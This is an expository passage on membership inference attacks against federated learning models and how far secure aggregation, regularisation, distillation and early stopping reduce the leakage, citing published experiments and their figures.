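Two experiments confirm that secure aggregation protects individual uploads. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), an attack on local models trained on CIFAR-10 had a precision of 61% to 70% when the server could read the uploads. Precision fell to about 50% when the server saw only masked uploads, as expected, since these look like random numbers. Mitrovska, Safari and colleagues (2024), in *Secure federated learning for Alzheimer's disease detection*, trained a classifier on brain scans from 618 people, divided among simulated clients. A shadow-model attack by the server could identify one client's training scans under ordinary averaging but not under secure aggregation.

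Mitrovska and colleagues caution that the global model can still leak. An attacker who only wants to know whether any client trained on a particular scan should, in theory, do as well against the global model as against a model trained on all the data in one place. This holds in the one-parameter dose model, where the global model's gap is exactly that of a single model trained in the same way on all the clinics' patients. Secure aggregation does not change the global model, so it does not change this gap.

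Secure aggregation hides the source of a record less reliably when the participants change. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a federation of pharmaceutical companies in which a participant could learn that some company had used a record, but not which one, as long as every company took part in every round. If one of ten companies leaves after a round and the other nine companies' models barely change in the next, subtracting the new sum of models from the previous one gives roughly the departing company's model. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche and Ács (2023) used simple linear models to extract such differences from many sums with changing participants. They inferred properties of a client's data rather than the membership of single records, and concluded that secure aggregation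 gives very limited privacy in practice.

Participants can keep every global model they receive. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging*, Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues (2021) tested what one of eight clients could learn from these models. The federation trained networks to estimate a person's age from a brain scan, using 8,356 scans from UK Biobank, a British health research database. These regression networks predict a number instead of a class, so they provide no class probabilities, but their errors and gradients can still be smaller on members. The attacking client trained an attack on the models' predictions and gradients from the last five rounds, using its own scans as examples of members and scans that no client had trained on as examples of non-members. It then used the attack to try to identify the other clients' training scans.

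Attack accuracy rose with the number of federation rounds. When all clients had similar data, it reached an average of 60% on one network and 58% on the other. Since the attack used only five recent rounds, the rise probably came from longer training rather than from access to more past models. The best attacks on centrally trained versions of the two networks were 78% and 83% accurate, though those attackers knew more of the training scans. The federated networks had also overfitted less. Their average error was 0.85 and 0.95 years larger on new scans than on training scans, compared with 1.74 and 2.11 years for the centrally trained networks.

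When clients differed in both the number and the ages of their patients, the reported average rose to 64%. But Gupta and colleagues averaged only the attacks that beat guessing, and fewer than half of the 56 attacker-target pairs did. A few pairs reached 80%. An attacker whose own patients are unlike the target's may learn the wrong signs of membership, so the same global model can expose one hospital's patients to some participants but not others.

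## How far regularisation reduces the leakage

Regularisation is any change to training meant to narrow the generalisation gap. A client can apply it without help from the server or other clients, so it is usually the first defence to try. Many clients already use it to make their models more accurate. How much it protects their records depends on which membership signal the method weakens and which attack the observer runs.

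### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay adds a penalty for large parameters to the average loss:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(\theta; z_i) + \lambda \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which shrinks each parameter by the same small proportion, $2\eta\lambda$, in every gradient step. Almost every batch pushes a parameter back up if it helps with many records, but a parameter that helps with only one record gets that push once per epoch and shrinks at all the remaining steps. Weight decay therefore mainly weakens what the network has learned about individual records. Once a network classifies all its training records correctly, it can lower its loss further by making the class scores larger. This usually takes larger weights, so the penalty also limits the network's confidence on members.

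The one-parameter dose model shows the benefit and the cost. Suppose a clinic measures doses relative to the model's starting dose, so that the model starts at zero, and trains it fully on 20 patients whose doses have a variance of 1. Without weight decay, the model predicts the patients' average dose $\bar{x}$. With weight decay, it predicts $\bar{x}/(1+\lambda)$. Each patient's influence on the prediction shrinks by the factor $1+\lambda$, and so does the generalisation gap. But the prediction now also falls short of the true average for the clinic's population. If that average is 0.25, the results are:

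| $\lambda$ | Generalisation gap | Average loss on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.050 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 1.028 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 1.051 |

Mild weight decay halves the gap and improves the predictions. Strong weight decay cuts the gap to a tenth, but the predictions are no better than without it.

Shokri and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2016, when they tested weight decay against their shadow-model attack. They trained networks with one hidden layer on the purchase and hospital data, each with 100 classes:

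| Data | $\lambda$ | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 0 | 66% | 92% |
| Purchases | 0.0001 | 68% | 87% |
| Purchases | 0.001 | 72% | 77% |
| Purchases | 0.01 | 63% | 53% |
| Hospital stays | 0 | 55% | 83% |
| Hospital stays | 0.0005 | 57% | 73% |
| Hospital stays | 0.001 | 56% | 66% |
| Hospital stays | 0.005 | 35% | 52% |

With the weight decay that made the purchase classifier most accurate, the attack was still right 77% of the time. Weight decay strong enough to bring the attack close to random guessing lowered test accuracy by 9 points on the purchase data and 22 points on the hospital data, compared with the most accurate setting for each. A clinic that tunes weight decay only for accuracy would therefore stop increasing it well before the attack fails.

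Dropout sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at each training step, but the trained network uses all of them for predictions. If a combination of values identifies one patient's slide, part of it will often be missing during training, so the network has to rely on features that many slides share. This makes the network rely less on features peculiar to its training data and lowers its confidence on members. Ordinary dropout does little in image networks because neighbouring values carry nearly the same information and can replace a missing one. Spatial dropout instead removes a whole feature map, the grid of values that records where one feature occurs in the picture.

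### Data augmentation and mixup

Data augmentation alters each record at random every time it passes through the network, for example by cropping, flipping or adding noise. Over 50 epochs, the network trains on 50 slightly different versions of a picture and has less opportunity to fit the exact pixels of any one version. This weakens attacks that compute the loss or gradient on the original picture, but it does not remove the signal, because all 50 versions come from the same member. An attacker who knows how the client crops its pictures can make several crops of the candidate in the same way and average their losses.

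Mixup trains the network on blends of two records and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_i + (1-m)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = m\,y_i + (1-m)\,y_j$$

If $m$ is 0.7, a blend might be 70% deer and 30% truck, and the network learns to give the two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. It rarely trains on a member alone or learns to classify one with full confidence. The client draws $m$ from a Beta distribution with parameter $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, all values of $m$ between 0 and 1 are equally likely. At $\alpha = 0.01$, about 95% of blends are more than 99% one picture, so mixup changes very little.

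### Soft labels and entropy penalties

An ordinary label gives the correct class a target probability of 1. Label smoothing takes a share of that probability and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With ten classes and a share of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others.

The gradient at the classification head is still $(p - y)h^\top$, but with label smoothing the error $p - y$ reaches zero at a lower confidence. Suppose the network gives a member's correct class a probability of 0.99. The error is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 with the ordinary label, so the next step raises the confidence further, but it is 0.99 − 0.91 = 0.08 with the smoothed label, so the next step lowers the confidence. Training settles at about 0.91, where the ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.094, compared with 0.010 at 0.99.

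If non-members still get a probability of 0.70, with a loss of 0.357, the softer target reduces the gap in loss from 0.35 to 0.26. But the two groups still do not overlap in this example, so an attacker who flags every record with a probability above 0.85 as a member is always right.

An entropy penalty rewards uncertain predictions directly. The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$ is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Bai and colleagues use such a penalty in one part of their defence. On the records it applies to, the client minimises

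$$-\ln p_y + \text{KL}(\tilde{y}\,\|\,p) - \mu H(p)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The soft label $\tilde{y}$ keeps that probability and divides the rest equally among the wrong classes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the prediction is from this label, so the middle term is zero when all the wrong classes are equally likely.

With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the middle term disappears. For $\mu = 0.5$, the total loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.90, so further training does not raise a member's confidence beyond that. Bai and colleagues set $\mu$ to only 0.005. At a confidence of 0.99, the entropy term then cancels about 2% of the pull towards certainty, so any effect probably comes mostly from evening out the probabilities of the wrong classes.

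Two other defences target the same signal. HAMP combines soft labels with an entropy penalty, and RelaxLoss raises the loss on training records to bring it closer to the loss on new ones.

### Distillation into a second model

In distillation, a teacher model supplies the training targets for a student model. The teacher usually divides its class scores by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities. Scores of 6, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002 at $T = 1$, but 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at $T = 4$. The student therefore learns from softer targets, which also show which classes the teacher treats as similar.

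If the student trains on the same private records as the teacher, distillation is another form of soft labelling, and those records are still members of the student's training set. If the student trains on public or synthetic records instead, no private record contributes a gradient to it, and information about the private records can reach it only through the teacher's outputs and, where the training records are synthetic, through the generator that produced them.

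### Eight methods against two attacks

Kaya, Hong and Dumitraş (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks*, compared eight regularisation methods on centrally trained image classifiers. They trained each network for 30 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and varied the strength of each method. They then tested two attacks: Yeom and colleagues' loss threshold, and a classifier that the attacker trains on the target's output probabilities for some known members and non-members.

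The table shows results on CIFAR-100 for six of the methods, each at the strength that most weakened the loss attack while losing less than 5% of the original accuracy. The figures are calculated from the relative changes that Kaya and colleagues report.

| Method | Test accuracy | Advantage of loss attack | Advantage of output-probability attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
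| Random cropping | 54.8% | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Distillation | 54.9% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Spatial dropout | 56.2% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Label smoothing | 60.5% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Weight decay | 55.9% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Dropout | 56.5% | 0.64 | 0.45 |

With accuracy loss limited to 2.5 points, random cropping removed about four fifths of the loss attack's advantage, ordinary dropout removed less than a tenth, and adding random noise to the pictures removed even less. The undefended network leaked little on the easier clothing pictures, where the attack's advantage was 0.10, and most methods removed most of that advantage.

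The methods protected much less when they were tuned for accuracy. When Kaya and colleagues chose the most accurate setting of each method, the loss attack's advantage fell by an average of only 14% on CIFAR-100, 22% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on the clothing pictures.

Combining methods reduced the leakage but also lowered accuracy. Random cropping with distillation cut the loss attack's advantage on CIFAR-100 to about 0.05 and test accuracy to 51.5%. Distillation with weight decay cut the advantage to a similar level but lost almost half of the original accuracy.

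### Regularisation that helps an attacker

Label smoothing made the CIFAR-100 classifier more accurate and weakened the loss attack, but it strengthened the attack on output probabilities. The smoothing setting that gave the highest accuracy raised the output-probability attack's advantage from 0.50 to 0.79.

Kaya and colleagues suggest that the network overfits to the smoothed labels. In the ten-class example, a member might get 0.91 for the correct class and exactly 0.01 for each of the others. A new picture of a deer might get 0.70 for deer, 0.20 for horse and very little for the rest. An attacker who looks only at the correct class finds the two pictures more alike than they would be without smoothing. An attacker who sees all ten probabilities can also see that the member's probabilities for the wrong classes are unusually even.

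Weight decay and mild distillation also weakened the loss attack and strengthened the other attack on both CIFAR datasets. At a temperature of 3 on CIFAR-100, distillation reduced the loss attack's advantage by 38% and raised the other attack's by 24%. At a temperature of 50, it eliminated nearly all of the other attack's advantage.

The evidence against augmentation is much weaker. Adding slight noise to the CIFAR-10 images raised the output-probability attack's advantage from 0.185 to about 0.20, an increase that may be due to chance. Random cropping weakened both attacks on all three datasets.

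Even where both attacks failed, the networks could still respond differently to members. Kaya and colleagues took pictures with a higher loss than the typical training picture, altered them in tiny steps until the network classified them confidently, and measured how large a change each picture needed. With distillation on CIFAR-100, the average change was 2.4 thousandths of the pixel range for training pictures and 6.7 thousandths for new ones. Combining random cropping with distillation, which had cut the loss attack's advantage to 0.05, still left a relative difference of 22% between the two averages.

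Kaya and colleagues did not turn this measure into an attack, and a difference between averages does not show that anyone could identify individual members. But every participant in a federation has the model parameters needed to compute the measure. The researchers warn that success against known attacks can create a false sense of privacy.

### Image shuffling and distillation in federations

In *CSVAR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a form of augmentation designed for federated clients. They first compared models at different stages of overfitting. Attacks had an AUC near 0.5 on moderately trained models and 0.70 on heavily overfitted ones.

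The method cuts a picture into regions, typically 16 pixels wide. It divides detailed regions into blocks 4 pixels wide and plain regions into blocks 8 pixels wide, then shuffles the blocks within each region, separately for each colour channel. It reshuffles the blocks every epoch, so the network cannot fit one fixed version of the picture.

Shuffling lowered the attack's AUC from 0.70 to 0.60, while adding strong random noise to the pictures lowered it to 0.66. With shuffling, a ResNet-50 lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 4.5 points on a small set of face photographs. The attack used only the model after training. A server that kept the uploads from every round would have more information. An attacker who knows the method could also shuffle a candidate picture before computing its loss.

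Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *A Unified Defense Framework Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, went further and kept private records out of the uploaded model's training. In every round, each client does the following:

1. It trains a teacher on its private records, with an entropy penalty.
2. It trains a generator on the same records and uses it to produce an equal number of labelled synthetic ones.
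3. It trains a student on the synthetic records, using their labels and the teacher's probabilities, and uploads only the student.

To counter malicious clients that tamper with training, the server then gives more weight to the students that most improve accuracy on a validation set.

The main tests used ten clients with similar data. The next table shows the accuracy of three attacks on the purchase data, where random guessing would score 50%. The bias attack tracks changes in the constants that the network adds to its scores.

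| Defence | Shadow-model attack | Bias attack | LiRA | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 68.2% | 78.5% | 80.3% |
| Entropy penalty only | 69.3% | 71.8% | 56.5% | 80.1% |
| Distillation only | 50.2% | 51.3% | 56.1% | 80.2% |
| Both | 50.4% | 50.9% | 52.1% | 79.6% |
| Both, with weighting by the server | 49.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 79.8% |

Distillation provided most of the protection against these attacks. The entropy penalty alone was effective against LiRA but left the shadow-model attack at 69.3%. With the penalty alone, the bias attack was slightly more accurate than with no defence.

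The penalty's formula, as printed, would reward confidence instead of uncertainty, because it adds to the loss a measure that is close to zero for a confident, correct prediction. Yet Zhang and colleagues show that members' predictions became less certain, so their code presumably differs from the formula.

The complete defence held the accuracy of all six attacks near 50% on all four datasets, and model accuracy fell by at most 0.74 points. But Zhang and colleagues report only attack accuracy, which can stay at 50% while an attack identifies a small number of members with near certainty. Their passive attackers are outsiders and other clients, who see the global model, whereas a curious server would see each client's student model separately in every round.

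### A signal that regularisation leaves in the gradient

The gradient of the head is one case of a general rule. For any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the gradient over a batch is

$$\sum_i \delta_i h_i^\top$$

where $h_i$ is the input that record $i$ produces at that layer and $\delta_i$ is its error signal. Regularisation can make the error signals smaller, but every row of the matrix is still a weighted sum of the members' inputs.

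An attack called ProjRes uses this structure by checking how much of a candidate's input vector can be reproduced from the rows of an uploaded gradient. Suppose a batch contains 16 texts, each with one input vector of 768 numbers, and the layer has enough outputs to separate them. The rows then span at most 16 of 768 possible directions. A member's vector lies entirely in the space they span, while a random vector has on average 2% of its squared length there. The difference is smaller in practice because real texts resemble one another more than random vectors do.

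In *FISGuard*, Jiang and Shen (2026) tested weight decay, dropout and label smoothing against this attack. Their 30 clients adapted the language models BERT and GPT-2 Large to classify texts, and each client took one training step on 16 texts per round. Across 12 combinations of model, dataset and training method, the regularisation methods kept the attack's AUC near 0.5 less consistently than Jiang and Shen's own defence. Their defence uses public data to fix the first matrix applied to the private inputs, so clients never upload its gradient.

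Each test used only 100 members and 100 non-members, and Jiang and Shen were comparing their own method with competing methods. The argument from the gradient formula does not depend on those results. A record's input vector enters the gradient the first time the client trains on that record, before the model has overfitted.

### Defences against attacks over many rounds

Bai and colleagues ran the most detailed of these comparisons, using the same ten-client CIFAR-100 federation as in their tests of skewed data. The attacker keeps a snapshot from every tenth round. With no defence and similar data on every client, the global model's test accuracy is 46%.

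Four of the seven attacks are the average-loss attack, SeqMIA and the two versions of FedMIA. Of the other three, one averages the gradient similarity over the rounds, and two measure how quickly the loss or the confidence changes.

Bai and colleagues compare their own method, CoFedMID, in which several clients coordinate their training, with defences that include mixup, RelaxLoss, HAMP and DP-SGD. DP-SGD limits the size of gradients and adds random noise to them. This can provide differential privacy, but the small amounts of noise used in this comparison imply only a weak guarantee.

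The table shows results for three of the attacks when five of the ten clients use a defence. Each entry gives the AUC, followed by the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Defence | Average loss | FedMIA-II | SeqMIA | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 / 10.5% | 0.82 / 12.4% | 0.89 / 10.6% | |
| Mixup | 0.52 / 13.6% | 0.64 / 14.9% | 0.80 / 1.2% | −6 |
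| RelaxLoss | 0.66 / 16.4% | 0.83 / 12.5% | 0.69 / 8.6% | 0 |
| HAMP | 0.56 / 11.2% | 0.61 / 15.0% | 0.77 / 13.2% | −10 |
| DP-SGD | 0.56 / 16.9% | 0.53 / 0.2% | 0.92 / 15.7% | −5 |
| CoFedMID | 0.50 / 3.3% | 0.51 / 0.5% | 0.59 / 0.7% | −3 |

Mixup lowers the AUC of the average-loss attack from 0.65 to 0.52, close to random guessing, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% the attack identifies 13.6% of the members, more than it did without a defence. HAMP and DP-SGD show the same pattern. Each of these defences works well against some attacks and poorly against others, and a client cannot choose which attack the server runs.

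Part of the problem is that only some clients use a defence. A defended client's model responds to its members much as it does to records from outside the federation. The other clients still train normally on their own records, which make up half of the non-members in this test. Bai and colleagues found that a defence can therefore widen the difference between a defended client's members and the other clients' records.

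Having every client use the defence does not solve it:

| Defence on all ten clients | FedMIA-II | SeqMIA | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.58 / 7.4% | 0.98 / 25.5% | −21 |
| HAMP | 0.64 / 3.4% | 0.99 / 59.7% | −14 |
| DP-SGD | 0.53 / 1.4% | 0.98 / 46.8% | −16 |
| CoFedMID | 0.54 / 0.5% | 0.69 / 0.6% | −4 |

When every client uses HAMP, the federation's accuracy falls from 46% to 32%, and the SeqMIA attack still identifies almost 60% of the members while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand.

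Bai and colleagues explain that methods against overfitting mainly protect the final model, while the server has also seen the model at every earlier stage of training. In the earlier example, a member's loss fell by half a standard deviation more than a non-member's in each round. If regularisation halves this difference and the random variation is independent between rounds, an attacker needs 64 rounds instead of 16 to collect the same evidence, which is still possible in a federation that runs for 100 rounds.

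This explains why a defence might fail against SeqMIA, but not why the attack does better with a defence than without one, when its AUC was 0.89. Some defences may leave a pattern of their own. HAMP changes the entropy and spread of the probabilities on training records, and SeqMIA uses both. That would not obviously explain the result for DP-SGD.

The result also depends on the network. When Bai and colleagues used a WideResNet on the same pictures, with five clients defended, mixup lowered SeqMIA's AUC from 0.98 to 0.52 and HAMP lowered it to 0.61. FedMIA-II still reached an AUC of about 0.7 against both defences.

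Bai and colleagues were comparing their own method with rivals, and some of their choices may have put the rivals at a disadvantage. They ran mixup with $\alpha = 0.01$, a setting that leaves most pictures almost unchanged. Its weak protection is therefore unsurprising, but it is unclear why such light mixing would lower accuracy by 21 points. The test may not be a good guide to how mixup performs at ordinary strength.

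### How CoFedMID limits exposure

CoFedMID requires a coalition of at least two clients that trust one another, such as hospitals under the same management. It has three parts.

In every round, a coordinator assigns each client in the coalition some of the classes, and the client trains only on its records from those classes. On CIFAR-100, the number of classes per client falls steadily from 50 in the first round to 20 in the last. The coordinator keeps the overlap between clients' classes small and makes sure the coalition covers every class.

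Second, from round 10, each client brings back some of the records it left out. It groups its records by their current loss and learns over the rounds which groups most improve the model on a validation set. The entropy penalty applies to the returned records, which are often unusual and therefore easier to identify.

Third, the clients add random noise to the last layers of their uploads. The coordinator chooses the noise so that it cancels in the server's average. With two equally large clients, one adds a random amount and the other subtracts the same amount.

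The server can get around the noise by attacking the coalition's combined model. With five clients in the coalition, FedMIA-II identified 5.4% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.5% when it attacked single clients. The same attack identified 1.5% when the combined clients were undefended, so by this measure CoFedMID increased the leakage, even though the AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.55.

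Skewed data also weakens the protection. At the strongest skew tested on CIFAR-100, with two clients defended, CoFedMID cut the true positive rate of the FedMIA-II attack from 76.0% to 0.2%, but the simpler average-loss attack still identified 11.6% of members, down from 49.9%.

Bai and colleagues also added the three parts one at a time, with half of the clients defended. On CIFAR-100, assigning classes alone lowered FedMIA-II's AUC from 0.82 to 0.51 and SeqMIA's from 0.89 to 0.59, but it also reduced accuracy by 4 points. Bringing records back recovered 2 of those points and raised SeqMIA's AUC to 0.64, and adding noise lowered it back to 0.59. Almost all of the protection therefore came from training on each record less often. With the full method, most records passed through the network about half as many times as in ordinary training.

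## How far early stopping reduces the leakage

Early stopping ends training before a model fits its training records as closely as it could. It requires no change to the network or the data, and it saves computation. It limits leakage because gradient descent tends to learn patterns that many records share before it fits details specific to single records.

A linear model shows why. Suppose that half of a clinic's 200 patients share a feature that predicts the outcome, and that one other patient has a feature nobody else has. Each feature has its own parameter, and the model minimises half the average squared error. The gradient averages over all 200 patients, so the pull on a parameter is proportional to the share $s$ of patients who have its feature. After $t$ steps, training has moved the parameter this fraction of the way to its best-fitting value:

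$$1 - (1 - \eta s)^t$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.2, each step covers 10% of the remaining distance for the shared feature and 0.1% for the feature unique to one patient. After 50 steps, the model has learned 99% of the shared feature and 5% of the unique one. After 1,000 steps, it has learned 63% of the unique feature, but the extra steps have taught it almost nothing more about the shared one. Deep networks do not separate features so neatly, but Nasr and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why snapshots from late epochs leaked more than those from early ones.

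### Choosing a checkpoint

To decide when to stop training, developers usually hold back some records as a validation set. After each epoch, they test the model on these records and save a copy of it, called a checkpoint. They stop once the validation result has not improved for a fixed number of epochs, called the patience, and keep the best checkpoint.

Suppose the clinic whose classifier ended at 100% training accuracy and 75% accuracy on new patients had saved two earlier checkpoints. The last two columns give the results of the correct-means-member rule:

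| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new patients | Membership advantage | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 78% | 72% | 0.06 | 53% |
| Middle | 92% | 76% | 0.16 | 58% |
| Final | 100% | 75% | 0.25 | 62.5% |

The classifier from the middle checkpoint is slightly more accurate on new patients than the final one, and stopping there reduces the attacker's advantage by about a third, to 0.16. Reducing it further, to 0.06, means accepting a classifier that misdiagnoses four more patients in every hundred.

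Accuracy on new records often levels off instead of peaking, so a clinic that picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy may train for much longer than it needs to. During this plateau, the loss on members keeps falling, as it did in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, so leakage grows while accuracy stays the same. A clinic that cares about privacy would do better to pick the earliest checkpoint whose accuracy is close to the best.

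### A baseline for other defences

Training for fewer epochs is a simple alternative to any defence that lowers a model's accuracy. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, therefore proposed early stopping as the baseline for more elaborate defences. They compared it with adversarial regularisation, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr designed specifically against membership inference.

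Adversarial regularisation trains an attacker alongside the classifier. At each step, the attacker, itself a neural network, first learns to tell the classifier's outputs on training records from its outputs on validation records. The classifier then takes a step to reduce

$$\ell + \lambda \ln I$$

where $I$ is the attacker's estimate of the probability that the training record is a member. The classifier thus learns to predict correctly while making its members look like non-members to this attacker. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to privacy.

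On the 100-class purchase data, the original evaluation had put attack accuracy at 67.6% without the defence and 51.6% with it, close to guessing. That evaluation relied on a neural network as the attacker. Song and Mittal attacked the same kind of classifier with simple thresholds on the probability of the correct class, one threshold for each class, which they set using a shadow model trained with the same defence. They also saved the undefended classifier after every epoch and picked a checkpoint about as accurate as the defended one. They repeated the comparison on the Texas hospital stays:

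| Data and training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Correct-means-member rule | Confidence thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases, no defence | 99.8% | 80.9% | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| Purchases, adversarial regularisation | 92.7% | 76.6% | 58.1% | 59.4% |
| Purchases, early stopping | 92.9% | 76.4% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Hospital stays, no defence | 81.0% | 52.3% | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Hospital stays, adversarial regularisation | 56.6% | 46.4% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
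| Hospital stays, early stopping | 59.3% | 47.9% | 55.7% | 59.4% |

On the purchase data, adversarial regularisation cut the attack's accuracy by about 8 points, half of the reported 16. Early stopping cut it by about as much, with nearly the same test accuracy. The defence had seemed much stronger because the neural-network attack didn't use evidence that could be detected with a threshold. On the hospital data, the classifier with early stopping leaked 0.8 points more than the one with adversarial regularisation but was also 1.5 points more accurate, so neither method was clearly better.

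On the purchase data, most of the reduction in leakage came from stopping before the classifier became very confident about its members. The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed only from 18.9 to 16.5 points, and the rule that every correctly classified record is a member worked almost as well as before. Using the classifier's confidence gained the attacker 7.6 points over that rule on the fully trained classifier, but only 1 point on the stopped one. On the hospital data, the accuracy gap shrank from 28.7 to 11.4 points, and confidence added about as much as before.

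Early stopping lowered both classifiers' test accuracy by 4.5 points on the purchase data and 4.4 on the hospital data, respectively. Unlike the clinic's classifier, they were still improving on new records when training stopped.

On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, Song and Mittal's thresholds reached 73.7% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack. Most of the apparent benefit of gradients on that network therefore came from comparing them with a weak black-box attack. On the purchase data, the gradient attack still led by about 6 points.

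Some defences reduce leakage more than early stopping does. *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* (Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) describes one called SELENA. It splits the training records into random overlapping subsets and trains a model on each. For every training record, it averages the predictions of only those models that did not train on it. These averages become the soft labels for a final model, which trains on all the records. On CIFAR-100, attack accuracy was 58.3% with SELENA and 63.6% with early stopping, at a similar test accuracy of about 74.6%. These attack accuracies correspond to membership advantages of 0.17 and 0.27.

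The improvement requires training many models instead of one, which may be too much for a small client. Tang and colleagues also designed the method for attackers who can only query the finished model, but a federation's server has the parameters. The final model also still trains directly on the private records.

### Early stopping in wide networks

The right time to stop depends on the size of the network. Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*. They proved results about weight decay for a simple classifier, but studied early stopping only through experiments on neural networks.

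The simple classifier is logistic regression, which gives each record a score $z$ and turns it into a probability $p(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for one of two classes. The proofs assume that the features follow bell curves, that the true labels depend on them through the same kind of formula, and that training reaches the exact minimum of the penalised loss. The numbers of records and parameters both grow without limit, in a fixed ratio. Under these assumptions, a training record's score is related to the score $z_{\text{out}}$ that it would get from a classifier trained without it:

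$$z = z_{\text{out}} + \gamma\,\bigl(y - p(z)\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is 1 or 0, depending on the record's class, and the positive number $\gamma$ depends on the features, the amount of data and the weight decay. Training on a record always moves its score towards the correct label, by an amount proportional to the error that remains after training. If the classifier gives a record's correct class a probability of 0.70 without training on that record, training on it raises the probability to 0.78 when $\gamma$ is 2 and 0.92 when $\gamma$ is 20.

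Tan and colleagues also proved that if the number of parameters per record keeps growing while the strength of weight decay stays fixed, the membership advantage of an attack with any fixed loss threshold approaches 1. A fixed amount of regularisation therefore cannot protect models of this kind as they keep growing.

For the experiments, they trained a two-layer network on the purchase data, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a translation model on pairs of sentences, each in several widths. A wider network has more parameters in every layer. The attacker used a loss threshold set separately for each record with the help of shadow models. Three results bear on when to stop:

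- When each network stopped at the epoch with the best validation accuracy, wider networks were generally more accurate but also leaked more.
- When each network stopped on reaching the same membership advantage, the wider ones had lower test error.
- When each network stopped on reaching the same, sufficiently low, validation error, the wider ones leaked less.

Wider networks also needed fewer epochs to reach a given membership advantage. Tan and colleagues infer that these networks learn the general structure of the data even faster than they fit individual records, so stopping early can take advantage of the difference. A client that switches to a wider network but trains for the same number of epochs could therefore increase the leakage, even though the wider network would leak less if training stopped sooner. This may also help explain why earlier comparisons of large and small models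 gave mixed results.

In these experiments too, membership advantage often kept rising after test error levelled off. Tan and colleagues advise against relying on early stopping alone, and they do not claim that wider networks always offer a better trade-off.

### Local epochs and federation rounds

A federation can train less by running fewer local epochs per round or fewer rounds. Clients can shorten their local training, but the server normally decides when to end training overall.

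With fewer local epochs, each client uploads a model closer to the global one. In Hu and colleagues' source inference experiments, cutting local epochs from ten to one made the attack much less successful on evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data. But the number of rounds stayed at 20, so the clients with one epoch also did only a tenth of the total training. The result therefore does not show whether spreading the same amount of training over more rounds reduces leakage.

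*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measured how much information the sum of the clients' updates gives the server about one client's data. Increasing local epochs from one to ten raised this amount by less than a factor of ten. It is unclear whether a few long rounds leak less than many short ones with the same total number of epochs. They would if information from different rounds added up, but successive rounds partly repeat the same information, so the comparison could go either way. The measure covers everything the updates reveal about the data and does not translate directly into the success of a membership attack.

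Training for fewer rounds limits how closely the models fit the records and how many models the server collects. In Gupta and colleagues' brain-scan federation, a participant's attack became more accurate as the rounds went on. But to choose a good time to stop, someone has to measure the global model's performance on suitable data.

A server with its own validation records can use them to decide when to stop training, but in medicine it may have none, or only records from a different population. Clients can instead report how well the global model performs on records they held back from training. However, a weighted average of these reports can hide overfitting at a small hospital, even if its local models began to overfit many rounds earlier.

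Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When to Stop Federated Learning*, avoid the need for real validation records by having generative AI produce synthetic ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Rounds*, dispense with validation data altogether. Their server calculates the distance $\delta_r$ between the global model's parameters after round $r$ and their starting values, and then the relative change in that distance:

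$$g_r = \frac{|\delta_r - \delta_{r-1}|}{\delta_{r-1}}$$

Training ends when $g_r$ has stayed below a threshold for a set number of rounds. The server needs only the global model, so the rule also works with secure aggregation.

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on images of skin lesions, blood cells and colon tissue, divided among 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Compared with stopping on validation results, training under their rule ran for an average of 45, 12 and 31 more rounds on the three datasets, and performance was 12.3%, 8.9% and 3.9% higher. Since a tenth of the clients took part in each round, each client would send about 4.5, 1.2 and 3.1 more uploads on average.

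The rule is meant to save computation without losing accuracy, and the experiments did not measure membership leakage. Small relative changes in the parameters do not show that a model has avoided overfitting, because a network that has fitted every training record also changes little. The relative change can also fall while training continues at full speed. If the distance grows by the same amount every round, the relative change after 100 rounds is only 1%. The additional rounds increase leakage, and a hospital would want to know by how much before accepting them for higher accuracy.

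### MemberShield

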